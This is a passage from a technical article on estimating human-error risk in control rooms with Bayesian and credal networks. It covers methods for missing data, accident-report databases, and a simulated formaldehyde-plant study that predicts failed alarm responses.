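|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

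This table gives all the correct risks in the earlier comparison. The same method works when dropout depends on attention. In that case, the risk is 0.34 when a dropout follows a high alarm rate. The method doesn't require knowing why the tracker fails, as long as the tracker fails in the same way in live use as in the training records.

That condition may not hold when a model moves from a simulator to a plant. Suppose the plant's data link also loses 20% of readings at random. "No reading" now occurs in 60% of failures and 28% of successes, so the correct risk after a high alarm rate and a missing reading is 0.36, but the network would still return 0.56. If the tracker logged why each reading was missing, the network could treat a lost gaze as evidence and ignore a lost connection. If nobody knows why readings go missing, it may be more honest to report a range than a single number. *Updating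 beliefs with incomplete observations* proposes a method that returns a range.

### Learning the tables with expectation-maximisation

Counting is enough to estimate a probability table from complete records. When records are incomplete, the standard method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing counts and updating the tables.

Take another invented set of records, this time for a network with an arrow from alarm rate to attention. There are 400 events with a high alarm rate, of which only 100 have an attention reading, and 50 of these readings are low. Of 600 events with a normal rate, 500 have a reading and again 50 are low. EM proceeds as follows:

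1. Start with a guess, for example that attention is low in 20% of events at either alarm rate.
2. In the expectation step, use the current tables to divide each incomplete event among its possible values. The 300 gaps at a high rate count as 60 low and 240 normal, and the 100 gaps at a normal rate count as 20 low and 80 normal.
3. In the maximisation step, recalculate the tables as if these counts were real. The share of low attention becomes (50 + 60) / 400 = 0.275 at a high rate and (50 + 20) / 600 = 0.117 at a normal rate.
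4. Repeat the second and third steps until the tables stop changing.

The second round gives 0.331 and 0.103. After ten rounds the estimates are 0.483 and 0.100, and they settle at 0.5 and 0.1, so attention is low in 26% of events overall. Counting only the available readings would give 17%, because the tracker lost most of its readings when the alarm rate was high.

In a larger network, the expectation step requires a full probability calculation for each incomplete record. *Hard and Soft EM in Bayesian Network Learning from Incomplete Data* (2020) explains that each round increases the probability the model assigns to the recorded data, so the process must converge. However, *A Bayesian Network Classifier that Combines a Finite Mixture Model* (2013) notes that it may converge to a local maximum, which is better than any nearby set of tables but not the best overall. Analysts therefore often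 run EM from several starting guesses and keep the best result, as *Improving parameter learning of Bayesian nets from incomplete data* (2011) describes.

EM's main assumption is that the values are missing at random. It fills each gap with the pattern found in similar events that have a reading. If the tracker loses operators more often when their attention is low, the remaining readings include too few cases of low attention, and EM fills the gaps with too many normal values. In the example where dropout depends on attention, its estimates would be 40% and 10% instead of 60% and 20%. With more data, the estimates would cluster more tightly around the wrong figures.

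Errors of this kind can be large in practice. *Missing Data*, a set of lecture notes from the University of São Paulo, describes a survey of music streaming users by Marlin and colleagues. Of the ratings users volunteered, 22% were the highest mark and 30% the lowest. When the researchers asked users to rate randomly chosen songs, 2% of ratings were the highest mark and 51% the lowest. People are more likely to rate music they like, so a model that filled the gaps from volunteered ratings would greatly overestimate how much people liked the songs they had not rated.

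### Drawing the reasons for the gaps

Analysts can include their assumptions about missing data in the graph itself. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) gives each incompletely recorded variable a missingness node, R, which is 0 when the value is recorded and 1 when it is missing. The arrows into R represent the causes of the gap. In the control room examples, R has no incoming arrow for the random network fault, one from the console for the partial log, and one from attention or stress for the unreliable eye tracker.

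The graph then determines which quantities somebody could estimate correctly with enough data. Mohan and Pearl call these quantities recoverable. If only the alarm rate affects whether the attention reading is missing, and the alarm rate is always on record, the derivation takes two steps:

P(attention, alarm rate) = P(attention | alarm rate) × P(alarm rate)

= P(attention | alarm rate, R = 0) × P(alarm rate).

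The second step is valid because R is independent of attention once the alarm rate is known. The first factor comes from the events with a reading and the second from all events. In the EM example, this gives 50/100 = 0.5 and 50/500 = 0.1 with no repeated rounds. *Efficient Algorithms for Bayesian Network Parameter Learning from Incomplete Data* (2014) extends the idea to whole networks and estimates their tables in a single pass over the data.

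Some data that are missing not at random are also recoverable. Suppose the eye tracker fails more often when the operator's heart rate is high, and inattentive operators forget to put on the heart-rate strap. Each gap depends on a variable that may itself be missing. Mohan and Pearl show that the full distribution is still recoverable in a graph of this shape. The method weights each complete record by the inverse of its estimated chance of being complete, so the types of event that usually lose a reading count for more. This requires some complete records for every combination of values.

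The main obstacle is a variable that affects its own missingness, as when low attention makes the tracker lose the attention reading. Mohan and Pearl prove that, in general, no algorithm can then recover the full distribution, however much data it has. For graphs without arrows between missingness nodes, they show that recovery is possible unless some variable is linked to its own missingness node, either directly or through a path on which arrows meet head to head at every node in between. *MissNODAG* (2024) cites a later result by Nabi and colleagues that covers graphs with arrows between missingness nodes.

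Even then, a further variable can sometimes rescue the estimate. In the example where dropout depends only on attention, 10,000 events would leave 960 readings of low attention, including 240 failures (25%), and 6,840 readings of normal attention, including 360 failures (5.3%). These two failure rates are correct, because at a given level of attention the tracker loses failures and successes equally often. The overall failure rate of 10% is also known. If p is the true share of events with low attention, then

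0.25 × p + 0.0526 × (1 − p) = 0.10,

which gives p = 0.24. By Bayes' rule, attention was low in 0.25 × 0.24 / 0.10 = 60% of failures, and the same calculation gives 20% for successes. The method is Mohan and Pearl's, applied here to invented numbers. It fails if attention has no connection with the outcome, because the equation then holds for every p.

The same records also fit a tracker whose dropouts depend only on the outcome, in which case the correct figures would be the 40% and 10% that the surviving readings show. Statistical analysis of these records cannot settle which explanation is right, so somebody has to find out how the tracker fails. Mohan and Pearl conclude that missing data are a causal problem as much as a statistical one.

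If two or more variables have gaps, an analyst can use the records to refute the assumption that the data are missing at random, but never to confirm it. For instance, the analyst could check, among events with a heart-rate reading and the same alarm rate, whether the eye tracker failed more often when the heart rate was high. If it did, the data are not missing at random.

The graph itself can also be wrong when researchers learn it from incomplete records. According to *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026), ignoring missing values generally creates spurious associations between independent variables, unless the data are missing completely at random. A program that learns the graph could then add arrows that do not belong there.

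### Imputation, regression and tree models

Other models can also handle missing data, some as well as a Bayesian network. With logistic regression, a live system has to fill in, or impute, the missing inputs. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* gives the example of a program that calculated the risk of nausea after surgery for patients who were under anaesthetic and could not answer questions. It recommends estimating the missing value from the patient's other data rather than using an overall average or leaving the input out.

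An average is a poor substitute for a missing reading even when the gaps are random. In the invented alarm task, attention is low in 24% of events. A logistic regression fitted to complete records and given "24% low" as its attention input returns a risk of 0.17 after a high alarm rate. The correct risk is 0.21, and the regression's estimate is too low because risk does not rise in a straight line with the input. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values for the missing reading, calculates a risk for each and averages the results. With enough draws and a good imputation model, it gives the same 0.21 as the network. However, *To impute or not to impute* (2025) points out that all model-based imputation assumes that values are missing at random, a weakness the network shares.

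A regression can use dropout as evidence too, if it has an extra input that records whether the reading is missing. In the alarm example, this would give the correct 0.56. A separate regression can also be fitted for each pattern of missing readings. Muller, Scornet and Josse (2025), in *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, prove that this comes close to the correct probabilities if the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution within each pattern, even when the values are missing not at random.

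Muller and colleagues compared the main methods on simulated data with five inputs, each missing about a quarter of the time, and training sets of 500 to 50,000 cases. When values were missing completely at random, multiple imputation and a version of EM for logistic regression did best. When the distribution of the inputs depended on which ones were missing, only the separate regressions appeared to converge on the correct probabilities. The EM version had the worst probability estimates in that test, yet it remained well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks agreed with observed frequencies. As in the alarm example, a model that is right on average can still give the supervisor the wrong risk for a particular case.

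But separate regressions need a lot of data. Five inputs have 32 possible patterns of gaps, and a plant with a few dozen recorded failures could not fit a model to each. Muller and colleagues found the problem milder in practice, because the ten most common patterns covered over 80% of the cases in 18 of 20 real datasets. On those datasets, imputation was generally more reliable than separate regressions, and adding the missingness inputs after imputation often made the predictions worse.

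Tree models such as XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees, accept missing values directly. At each split, the program learns from the training data which branch to use when a value is missing, so the model can also learn that a missing reading is a bad sign. Filling the gaps first can still work better. *Early Attrition Prediction for Web-Based Interpretation Bias Modification to Reduce Anxious Thinking* used XGBoost to predict who would drop out of three online programmes for anxiety. Filling the gaps with data from similar participants before running XGBoost improved accuracy every time, from 72% to 86% in one programme and from 91% to 92% in another. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), which removes inputs to see how predictions change, found signs on two medical datasets that XGBoost's built-in handling may increase the distortion from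 missing inputs.

All these methods can perform worse when the reasons data are missing change between training and use. In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026), imputation that takes the prediction task into account beat the best conventional method in 80% of comparisons when data were missing completely at random in training and not at random in testing. It did so in only 23% when data were missing not at random in training and at random in testing. A team that chose its imputation method in a simulator could therefore find that another method works better in the plant.

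The best reason to use a Bayesian network in a control room is that failures are rare. One set of probability tables covers every pattern of missing readings, and an engineer who knows how the eye tracker fails can fill in the table for its missingness node without waiting for hundreds of failures. If data were plentiful and the reasons for missing readings were stable, a regression or tree model could do equally well.

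### What happens when researchers remove inputs

The claim that Bayesian networks tolerate missing inputs has some experimental support from medicine. In *Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks*, Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues (2025) built networks from the records of 9,940 Danish patients referred for suspected lung cancer. The inputs were age, sex, smoking and 20 blood tests. The researchers deleted 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the values at random and learned the networks' probability tables with expectation-maximization (EM). They repeated this for two types of graph, one drawn by clinicians and one learned from the data, and for two ways of dividing the blood results into classes.

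The deletions hardly affected how well the networks ranked patients. The area under the curve, the chance that a model gives a random patient with cancer a higher risk than a random patient without it, stayed between about 0.74 and 0.76. An earlier machine learning model had reached 0.77 on the same patients, but Henriksen and colleagues did not test it with values deleted. Predicted risks up to 40% were close to the actual rates of cancer at every level of deletion. Above 40%, the networks overestimated the risk. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 50 to 60%, only 40 to 50% had cancer.

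For a system with an alert threshold, the size of each risk estimate matters as well as the ranking. In the published results, deleting 10% of the values reduced the share of cancer patients with a predicted risk above 50% in all four versions of the network, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. In the version with a learned graph and standard clinical classes, for example, it fell from 36.5% to 32.7%. Summing out tends to have this effect because, with less evidence, the estimates move towards the base rate, which was 25% here. In a control room with a fixed threshold, lost readings could therefore mean fewer warnings, even if the network still ranked events correctly.

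The test was also easier than a control room would be. Many of the blood results overlap, so when one is missing another can partly replace it. For example, one test counts neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and another counts all white blood cells. An operator model with an alarm rate and one eye tracker has no such overlap. More importantly, Henriksen and colleagues deleted the values completely at random. They acknowledge that real gaps may behave differently and plan to test the networks on data with naturally missing values. An equivalent test for a control room would delete eye-tracker readings more often in runs that ended in failure, and check calibration separately for events with and without a reading.

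## Learning from incomplete accident reports: networks with interval probabilities

Missing data is a bigger problem when the records are accident reports. Investigators leave some factors out, and many combinations of factors appear in no recorded accident, so large parts of a probability table stay empty. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and elsewhere have been building Bayesian networks from such reports for several years. Their most cautious version uses an interval for each probability they could not estimate.

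### What the accident database records

In *Analysis and estimation of human errors from major accident investigation reports*, Morais, Moura and colleagues argue that accident investigations capture context that simulators miss. Operators in a simulator know that their actions have no consequences, and often that somebody is watching. After a major accident, a large and skilled team has time to trace how management, equipment and people interacted.

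The data come from MATA-D, the Multi-Attribute Technological Accidents Dataset, which covers 238 major accidents in several industries. The accidents happened between 1953 and 2013, according to *Distortion models for estimating human error probabilities*, by Alonso-Martín, Montes and Miranda. The compilers checked each report against 53 items from CREAM, an older method of human reliability analysis (HRA). Of these, 14 are types of error, such as missing an observation or acting at the wrong time. The other 39 are performance shaping factors (PSFs), which may be organisational (poor maintenance), technological (incomplete information on a display) or personal (distraction). An item gets a 1 if the report contains evidence of it and a 0 if not.

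A 0 can mean either that the factor was absent or that the investigators did not look for it, recognise it or write it down. Six of the 53 items do not appear in any of the reports. Organisational problems appear in 95% of the accidents, technological ones in 82% and human ones in 57%. Part of that difference may come from which evidence survives, since a broken valve is easier to find afterwards than a moment of distraction. If so, the omissions are not random, and methods that assume they are will not correct for them.

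### Why most columns are empty

These studies give each combination of the parents' values its own column, so ten yes-or-no parents give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns. The 238 accidents can fill at most 238 columns, leaving at least 786 empty, and they probably fill far fewer because many accidents share a combination. *Attempt to predict human error probability in different industry sectors* (Morais, Moura and colleagues, 2018) describes a network in which one node has 19 parents and therefore 524,288 columns.

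A program cannot calculate with an empty column, because the probabilities in each column must add up to 1. Morais, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2021), in *Robust data-driven human reliability analysis using credal networks*, review the usual ways to fill the gaps. The simplest is to make all outcomes equally likely, which some software does by default. This sets the error probability to 0.5 for every unrecorded combination, even if the error is rare. Experts can supply better numbers, but they are prone to bias and overconfidence, and people have trouble judging more than three factors at once. Interpolating between columns with data usually assumes that each factor always changes the error probability in the same direction.

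Another option is a simpler form of table that needs fewer numbers. The most common is noisy-OR, which gives each factor i a probability pᵢ of causing the error on its own. When several factors are present,

P(error) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Ten parents then need ten numbers instead of 1,024. If distraction causes an error with probability 0.1 and a poor display with probability 0.2 (invented figures), the probability of an error when both are present is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The formula assumes the factors act independently, so it cannot represent a poor display that matters only when the operator is distracted. Analysts can also merge similar factors until every column has data, but this assumes the merged factors have the same effect.

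In their earlier networks, the Liverpool researchers instead gave some nodes a third value, "no data", with probability 1 in every empty column. This shows where data are missing, but the published human error probability (HEP) counts none of those cases as errors. For actions of the wrong type, Morais and colleagues report an HEP of 0.102 and a "no data" probability of 0.130. If all the "no data" cases were errors, the HEP would be 0.232, a sum the study does not give.

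The third value may also help explain why two of the networks differ. The probability of a missed observation is 0.0039 in the 2018 network and 0.157, about 40 times as high, in the later one, which comes from the same database. The two networks have different graphs, and a node with more parents has more empty columns, so more of its probability can go to "no data", leaving less for "error".

### Calculating with an interval

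A credal network has the same kind of graph as a Bayesian network, but some of the probabilities in its tables are ranges. It represents all the Bayesian networks whose tables fall within those ranges. Calculations with it produce the lowest and highest probabilities that these networks give. Morais and colleagues enter a range from 0 to 1 in each empty column and keep single numbers in the others.

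In this example with invented figures, an operator may miss a reading because the display is poor (probability 0.3) or because they are distracted (probability 0.1). The two causes are independent, and no recorded accident involved both.

| Display | Distraction | Probability of this combination | Probability of error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
| Poor | No | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.0540 |
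| Good | Yes | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.0210 |
| Poor | Yes | 0.03 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.0300 |

The probability of error is between 0.107 and 0.137. The width of the interval, 0.03, is the probability of the combination that nobody has recorded. An unrecorded combination therefore has little effect on the overall estimate if it is rare.

Live evidence changes the interval. If the supervisor knows that the display is poor but not whether the operator is distracted, the interval is 0.18 to 0.28. If the operator is distracted and the state of the display is unknown, it is 0.21 to 0.51. If both problems are present, it is 0 to 1. The interval tends to widen as bad conditions accumulate, which is when a supervisor most needs an estimate, because few past accidents had the same combination of conditions.

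Given a missed reading, the probability of distraction is between 0.20 and 0.37. If only one column is empty, the program can find such bounds by trying 0 and 1 for the missing value. If many are empty, it has to search for the combinations of values that give the lowest and highest probabilities, which can take a long time.

### The tank-venting study

The 2021 study applies the method to floating vessels that store oil at sea. When pressure builds up in a storage tank, the crew opens a valve to release gas. Depending on the wind, the vapour can drift towards the process plant, where it may ignite or trip a gas detector and shut down production. Morais and colleagues used written procedures, risk analyses and incident reports to divide the operation into tasks for four teams. They acknowledge that a more realistic model would have required interviews and a walk through the task with the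 crew.

They then assigned each task one of the CREAM error types and a set of PSFs, and took almost all the human error tables from MATA-D. The figure for checking the tank pressure is therefore based on missed observations in major accidents of all kinds, and not on how often crews misread tank pressure. The main results were:

| Task | Error type | Probability of error | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
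| Check the wind | Missed observation | 0.159 | 0 |
| Check for lightning | Incorrect prediction | 0.034 to 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Check the tank pressure | Missed observation | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Open or close the valve | Action of the wrong type | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Inform the other teams | Action out of sequence | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Decide whether to vent | Inadequate plan | 0.08 to 0.34 | 0.26 |
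| Stay on standby | Action at the wrong time | 0.06 to 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Stop work that could cause sparks | Action out of sequence | 0.16 to 0.63 | 0.47 |

The lightning check has four PSFs and 16 columns, five of them empty. Four of the empty columns combine cognitive bias with adverse ambient conditions, which never occur together in the database. These combinations also have a low probability in the model, so the interval is narrow.

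The two widest intervals have a different cause. MATA-D records only whether an error type occurred in an accident, not how many times or by whom. In the model, stopping the work depends on three subtasks, all with the same error type as the task itself. The accident records therefore cannot show one team acting out of sequence while another does not, so the columns for such cases would stay empty no matter how many reports the compilers added.

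The probability of an emergency shutdown is between 0.00006 and 0.13, and that of a fire is between 0.00000008 and 0.0000006. Morais and colleagues call the safety and financial risks very low. That description fits the fire estimate, but not a shutdown probability that could be as high as 13%.

A second model, which merged some tasks, gave narrower intervals, and the two models agreed on the most influential factor in 63% of comparisons. The intervals account for gaps in the probability tables but not for uncertainty about the structure of the graph.

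### What a narrow interval is worth

A narrow interval may still rest on very little data. Alonso-Martín and colleagues object that a single new accident can turn a column from "anywhere between 0 and 1" into an exact figure. The figure is 1 if that accident involves the error and 0 otherwise. In the lightning table, seven of the 16 columns have an error probability of exactly zero. The network treats the error as impossible in those conditions, although a few accidents without it would be enough to produce each zero.

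Alonso-Martín and colleagues propose adding a small margin of uncertainty to every estimate. They suggest keeping it below 1/239, roughly the share of the database that one more accident would make up. In a smaller MATA-D network, a margin of 0.0005 turns an exact probability of 0.130 for faulty diagnosis into a range of 0.129 to 0.132. For a missed observation, the range shrinks from 0.155–0.168 to 0.155–0.163, because empty columns no longer get the full interval. However, the analyst has to choose the margin, and the intervals for unrecorded combinations start from an assumed error probability of zero, which is optimistic for conditions nobody has studied.

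*Handling the uncertainty with confidence in human reliability analysis*, a follow-up by the original group (Morais, Ferson and colleagues), also addresses the problem. According to Alonso-Martín and colleagues, the width of each interval depends on how much data the column is based on, so one accident no longer counts as certainty.

### Acting on a wide interval

A supervisor deciding whether to step in may find an interval of 6% to 51% hard to use, but Morais and colleagues argue that a single number hides the lack of data and gives unjustified confidence. They advise treating the lower bound as the best case and the upper bound as the worst. An interval of 0 to 1 cannot support a decision, so the analyst should collect more data or apply a penalty. They warn that more data may not narrow an interval if the combination really is rare.

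Their rules for comparing factors generally favour the one with the higher upper bound. They would tackle a factor at 0.05 to 0.25 rather than one at 0.10 to 0.15. They accept that others might prefer to spend money on the more certain factor, and recommend that each organisation agree on one rule. In the model of the check for boats and helicopters, adverse ambient conditions have the highest upper bound and insufficient skills the highest lower bound, so which factor gets fixed depends on the rule chosen.

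These rules suit a manager planning improvements. In a control room, an interval helps if it lies entirely on one side of the alert threshold. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is 0.20. A distracted operator (0.21 to 0.51) triggers an alert whatever the missing probability is. With a poor display (0.18 to 0.28), the interval crosses the threshold, but the supervisor can check whether the operator is distracted. If not, the probability is exactly 0.20, but if so, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only more past cases would narrow that range, so the supervisor has to fall back on a precaution, such as sending a second person.

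Speed is another obstacle. The larger tank-venting model took an average of 3.2 hours per node on a powerful computer and would take about 20 hours on an ordinary laptop. A plant would have to calculate the likely cases in advance or use a much smaller network.

### A database with no uneventful shifts

An HEP requires a count of opportunities for error. MATA-D has no such count because, like Mahadevan's nuclear incident reports, it covers only events that went wrong. Morais and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 0.159 for the wind check as 159 misreadings in every thousand readings. The data do not support this interpretation, because the figure describes how common missed observations are among accidents with the relevant factors.

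Another invented example shows the difference. Over a million shifts, maintenance is poor on 10% and operators miss a key reading on 10%, independently of each other:

| Maintenance | Key reading | Shifts | Accidents per 1,000 shifts | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Seen | 810,000 | 1 | 810 |
| Good | Missed | 90,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Poor | Seen | 90,000 | 10 | 900 |
| Poor | Missed | 10,000 | 20 | 200 |

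Operators missed the reading in 1,100 of the 2,810 accidents, or 39%, although they miss it on only 10% of shifts. To recover the true rate, an analyst would need

P(error) = P(error | accident) × P(accident) / P(accident | error),

which here is 0.39 × 0.00281 / 0.011 = 0.10. An accident database supplies only the first of the three terms. The other two require information about ordinary shifts, for example from operating records that count how often crews perform a task.

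Selection can also distort the links between factors. In the example, maintenance has no effect on whether operators miss the reading. Among the accidents, however, they missed it in 53% of cases with good maintenance and 18% of cases with poor maintenance, as if poor maintenance made them more careful. The reason is that an accident at a well-maintained plant usually needs some other cause. (The distortion depends on how the causes combine. It would disappear if the two together caused 100 accidents per 1,000 shifts instead of 20.)

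Something similar may have happened in the earlier MATA-D network, where setting all the organisational factors to "bad" lowered the probability of a missed observation. Morais and colleagues suggest that people perform better to make up for a badly run organisation. Selection could also produce this result, and so could chance, because some columns contain few accidents.

The same study compared its HEPs with published values for 12 error types. Seven were within a factor of ten, and the other five within a factor of a hundred. The rank correlation was only 0.20 and not statistically significant. For actions out of sequence, the network gave 0.30 and the reference 0.003. Morais and colleagues suggest that the missing opportunities may explain such differences, since the reference values also count errors that caused no accident. However, the reference was a weak standard because some of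 its values came from expert judgement.

Larger databases are on the way. *AI tools for human reliability analysis* (Johnson, Morais and Patelli, 2023) presents tools to reduce the work of reading reports and building models by hand. These tools could fill some of the empty columns, but more accident reports would not add data on uneventful shifts.

### Building tables from about thirty events

Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland accept that experts must fill some of the gaps, and try to make their judgements easy to check. Podofillini and Dang (2023), in *Bayesian Networks from Scarce Data and Expert Judgment*, work with about thirty operational events involving errors of commission (wrong actions rather than missed steps). Analysts had rated the factors in each event and how strongly the situation pushed the operators towards the error. The procedure, which is also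 the subject of *A traceable process to develop Bayesian networks from scarce data* by Podofillini, Reer and Dang (2023), has three steps:

1. Experts assess a small set of anchor cases, and an algorithm interpolates the rest of the tables from these and part of the event evidence.
2. A Bayesian update adjusts the tables to the first set of events.
3. A second update adjusts them to the other set, which allows a check of the network in between.

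Suppose, with invented numbers, that interpolation gives an error probability of 0.20 for some combination and the analyst gives this estimate the weight of ten past cases. Two new cases then occur, both with errors. A standard update raises the probability to (0.20 × 10 + 2) / (10 + 2) = 0.33. In the credal network, the same two cases would change the probability in an empty column from the interval "0 to 1" to exactly 1.

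This method doesn't require asking experts for each probability directly. A reviewer who disagrees with an anchor or an event rating can change it and rerun the algorithm, and the same inputs always give the same tables. The network also gives a usable number for every situation, which suits a live display better than an interval of 0 to 1. But the number looks equally reliable whether it comes from several events or from interpolation alone, so a display would also have to show how much evidence supports it.

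All thirty or so events involve errors, so selection bias is still a problem. The events can show which conditions make an error of commission more likely, but the overall level of the probabilities depends on expert judgement. If that level were ten times too high, we could not tell from the events alone.

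## Predicting failed alarm responses in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Accident reports leave out the shifts on which nothing went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate how often operators fail. Simulator experiments record successes as well as failures. In August 2025, Amazu and colleagues published the results of a simulator experiment in which they tried to predict whether an operator would respond to an alarm correctly, using the simulated plant's logs.

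The researchers deliberately left wearable sensors out of the prediction. Eye trackers and EEG caps, which record brain activity, can reveal a lot about an operator's workload, but they can be intrusive and need controlled conditions. A plant's control system already stores alarms and operators' actions in a database called a historian. Plants rarely analyse the records of operators' actions, and an earlier attempt at a gas production company had difficulty because of how the company had recorded those actions.

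Amazu and colleagues had some reason to expect useful signals in the logs. They cite a study at the Halden research facility in Norway that classified operators' workload from speech, alarms and use of the controls. Its best models were right 61% of the time for crews and 72% for single operators, and the number of alarms was among the most useful inputs.

### The plant, the volunteers and the faults

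The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by partly oxidising methanol with air. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a control desk with three screens. One shows the whole plant, another shows the section the operator has opened, and the third lists the alarms. The simulator has 80 alarms and can produce nuisance alarms and alarm floods.

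The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, with some doctoral students and professors. After a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each of them faced three faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

- **Scenario 1 (low complexity):** the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
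- **Scenario 2 (medium complexity):** the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and adjust the pump power in the meantime to keep up the pressure in the tank.
- **Scenario 3 (high complexity):** a fault in the heat recovery section threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off a flood of alarms. The operator cannot repair it from the control room, and has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant is assumed to have fixed it.

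Everyone did the scenarios in this order, so the hardest one was also the last. By then, practice should have made failure less likely and tiredness should have made it more likely, but the experiment can't separate either effect from the difficulty of the fault.

The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before. Group 1 had plain white alarms and paper procedures. Group 2 also had alarms coloured by priority, group 3 had on-screen procedures instead of paper ones, and group 4 had an AI adviser as well. The analysis covers 87 people (22, 23, 21 and 21). The researchers do not explain why the other five are missing, which would matter if, for example, recordings failed more often in runs that went badly.

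The AI adviser is also partly a Bayesian network, but it models the plant fault and how to respond to it, not the chance of human error. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) combined a dynamic influence diagram with reinforcement learning. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for the available actions and the value of each outcome, so it can recommend the action with the best expected result. The dynamic version repeats this over time. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The adviser detects the fault early, warns of its consequences and shows a shortened procedure for the current situation. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that it can improve performance and reduce workload, but that operators may understand the situation less well if they come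 to depend on it.

Members of the same team have applied Bayesian networks to operators as well as to plant faults. Briwa, Madsen and Leva (2025) presented *Classifying Control Room Operators' Performance Using Bayesian Networks* at a European conference on reasoning under uncertainty.

### What the logs measured

A run of scenario 1 or 2 counts as a success if the tank pressure is normal or rising at the end and the plant has not shut down. A run of scenario 3 counts as a failure if the reactor sets off its "high high" temperature alarm. Amazu and colleagues extracted several measures of behaviour from the logs, and the times run from the start of the fault, one minute into the run:

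| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Until the operator switches the nitrogen valve to manual | Same | Until the operator switches the cooling water to manual |
| Response time | Until the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve | Until the switch to the backup supply | Time of the last action before the temperature surges |
| Number of alarms | All activations, including repeats | Same | Same |
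| Acknowledgements | Alarms the operator acknowledges | Same | Same |
| Screens opened | Plant sections the operator opens | Same | Same |

The models also received the scenario and the group as inputs. Unlike the SPAR-H network, and this is a major difference, they used no analyst ratings of performance shaping factors (PSFs). A computer could calculate all the inputs automatically if it knew which fault had occurred.

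It is less clear which inputs the network used. The paper first lists only measures of behaviour, the scenario, the group and the number of alarms. Later lists add "accuracy" (how far the operator's setting was from the one in the procedure) and, in one place, recovery time (how long the pressure alarm took to clear). Recovery time would nearly reveal the outcome in scenarios 1 and 2. Neither measure appears in the published ranking of inputs, so the network may not have used them.

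### Naive Bayes and the tree-augmented version

The simplest network for this task is naive Bayes. It has an arrow from the outcome to each input and no arrows between inputs, so it treats the inputs as independent once the outcome is fixed. For an outcome C and inputs x₁ to xₙ,

P(C | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(C) × P(x₁ | C) × … × P(xₙ | C).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The computer calculates the right-hand side for failure and for success, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. The earlier example with a high alarm rate and low attention used this model. The model needs little data because each table describes only one input.

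Its weakness is double counting. About 65% of scenario 3 runs failed, based on the success rates that Amazu and colleagues published, so the odds of failure were 1.82 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a high alarm count occurs in 95% of failed runs and 85% of successful runs in this scenario, because the fault causes a flood of alarms either way. A high count is then only weak evidence of failure. It multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.85, which raises the risk from 0.65 to 0.67.

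Now suppose high counts are much rarer in the other two scenarios, occurring in 30% of failures and 5% of successes. Over all three scenarios, they occur in 81% of failures and 18% of successes. Naive Bayes uses these overall figures even when the scenario is known, so it multiplies the odds of failure by about 4.5 and returns a risk of 0.89. Most of that increase comes from counting the fact that this is scenario 3 a second time.

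A tree-augmented naive Bayes network (TAN) reduces the problem by letting each input have one other input as a parent, in addition to the outcome. The program builds it as follows:

1. For each pair of inputs, calculate how much knowing one reveals about the other once the outcome is fixed. This is the conditional mutual information, I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | C) = Σ P(xᵢ, xⱼ, c) × ln [P(xᵢ, xⱼ | c) / (P(xᵢ | c) × P(xⱼ | c))], summed over all values.
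2. Join the inputs into a tree, without loops, that has the largest possible total of these values.
3. Choose one input as the root and point the arrows away from it.
4. Add an arrow from the outcome to every input.

In the invented example, an arrow from scenario to alarm count would give the correct risk of 0.67. The tables stay small because no input has more than two parents. In the published network, the scenario is the root and most of the arrows come from it. The exception is the number of acknowledgements, which depends on the level of support.

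To divide the times and counts into classes, Amazu and colleagues used a method that chooses the cut points by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share p of the runs in a class fail, the entropy is

H = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when all the runs in a group end the same way and highest, at 0.69, when half of them fail. Suppose 8 of 20 runs fail, giving an entropy of 0.67. A cut at 12 alarms separates 10 runs with one failure from 10 runs with seven, and the average entropy drops to 0.47. A cut at 6 alarms separates 4 runs with no failures from 16 runs with eight, and the average drops only to 0.55. The program therefore cuts at 12, then looks for further cuts within each group, and stops when none lowers the average entropy enough.

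This makes the classes less arbitrary than ones an expert chooses, because the cuts fall where the failure rate changes. But the method uses the outcomes to choose the cuts, so including the test runs would make the results look better than they should. Amazu and colleagues avoided this by choosing the cuts again from the training runs each time they divided the data.

### How well the models predicted failure

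The researchers randomly divided the data into training and test sets 1,000 times, keeping the share of failures constant. Each test set had 82 runs, of which 23 were failures. A run counted as a predicted failure if the network estimated its risk of failure at above 50%. On average, the TAN network correctly predicted 17.9 of the 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure in 3.5 of the 59 successful runs.

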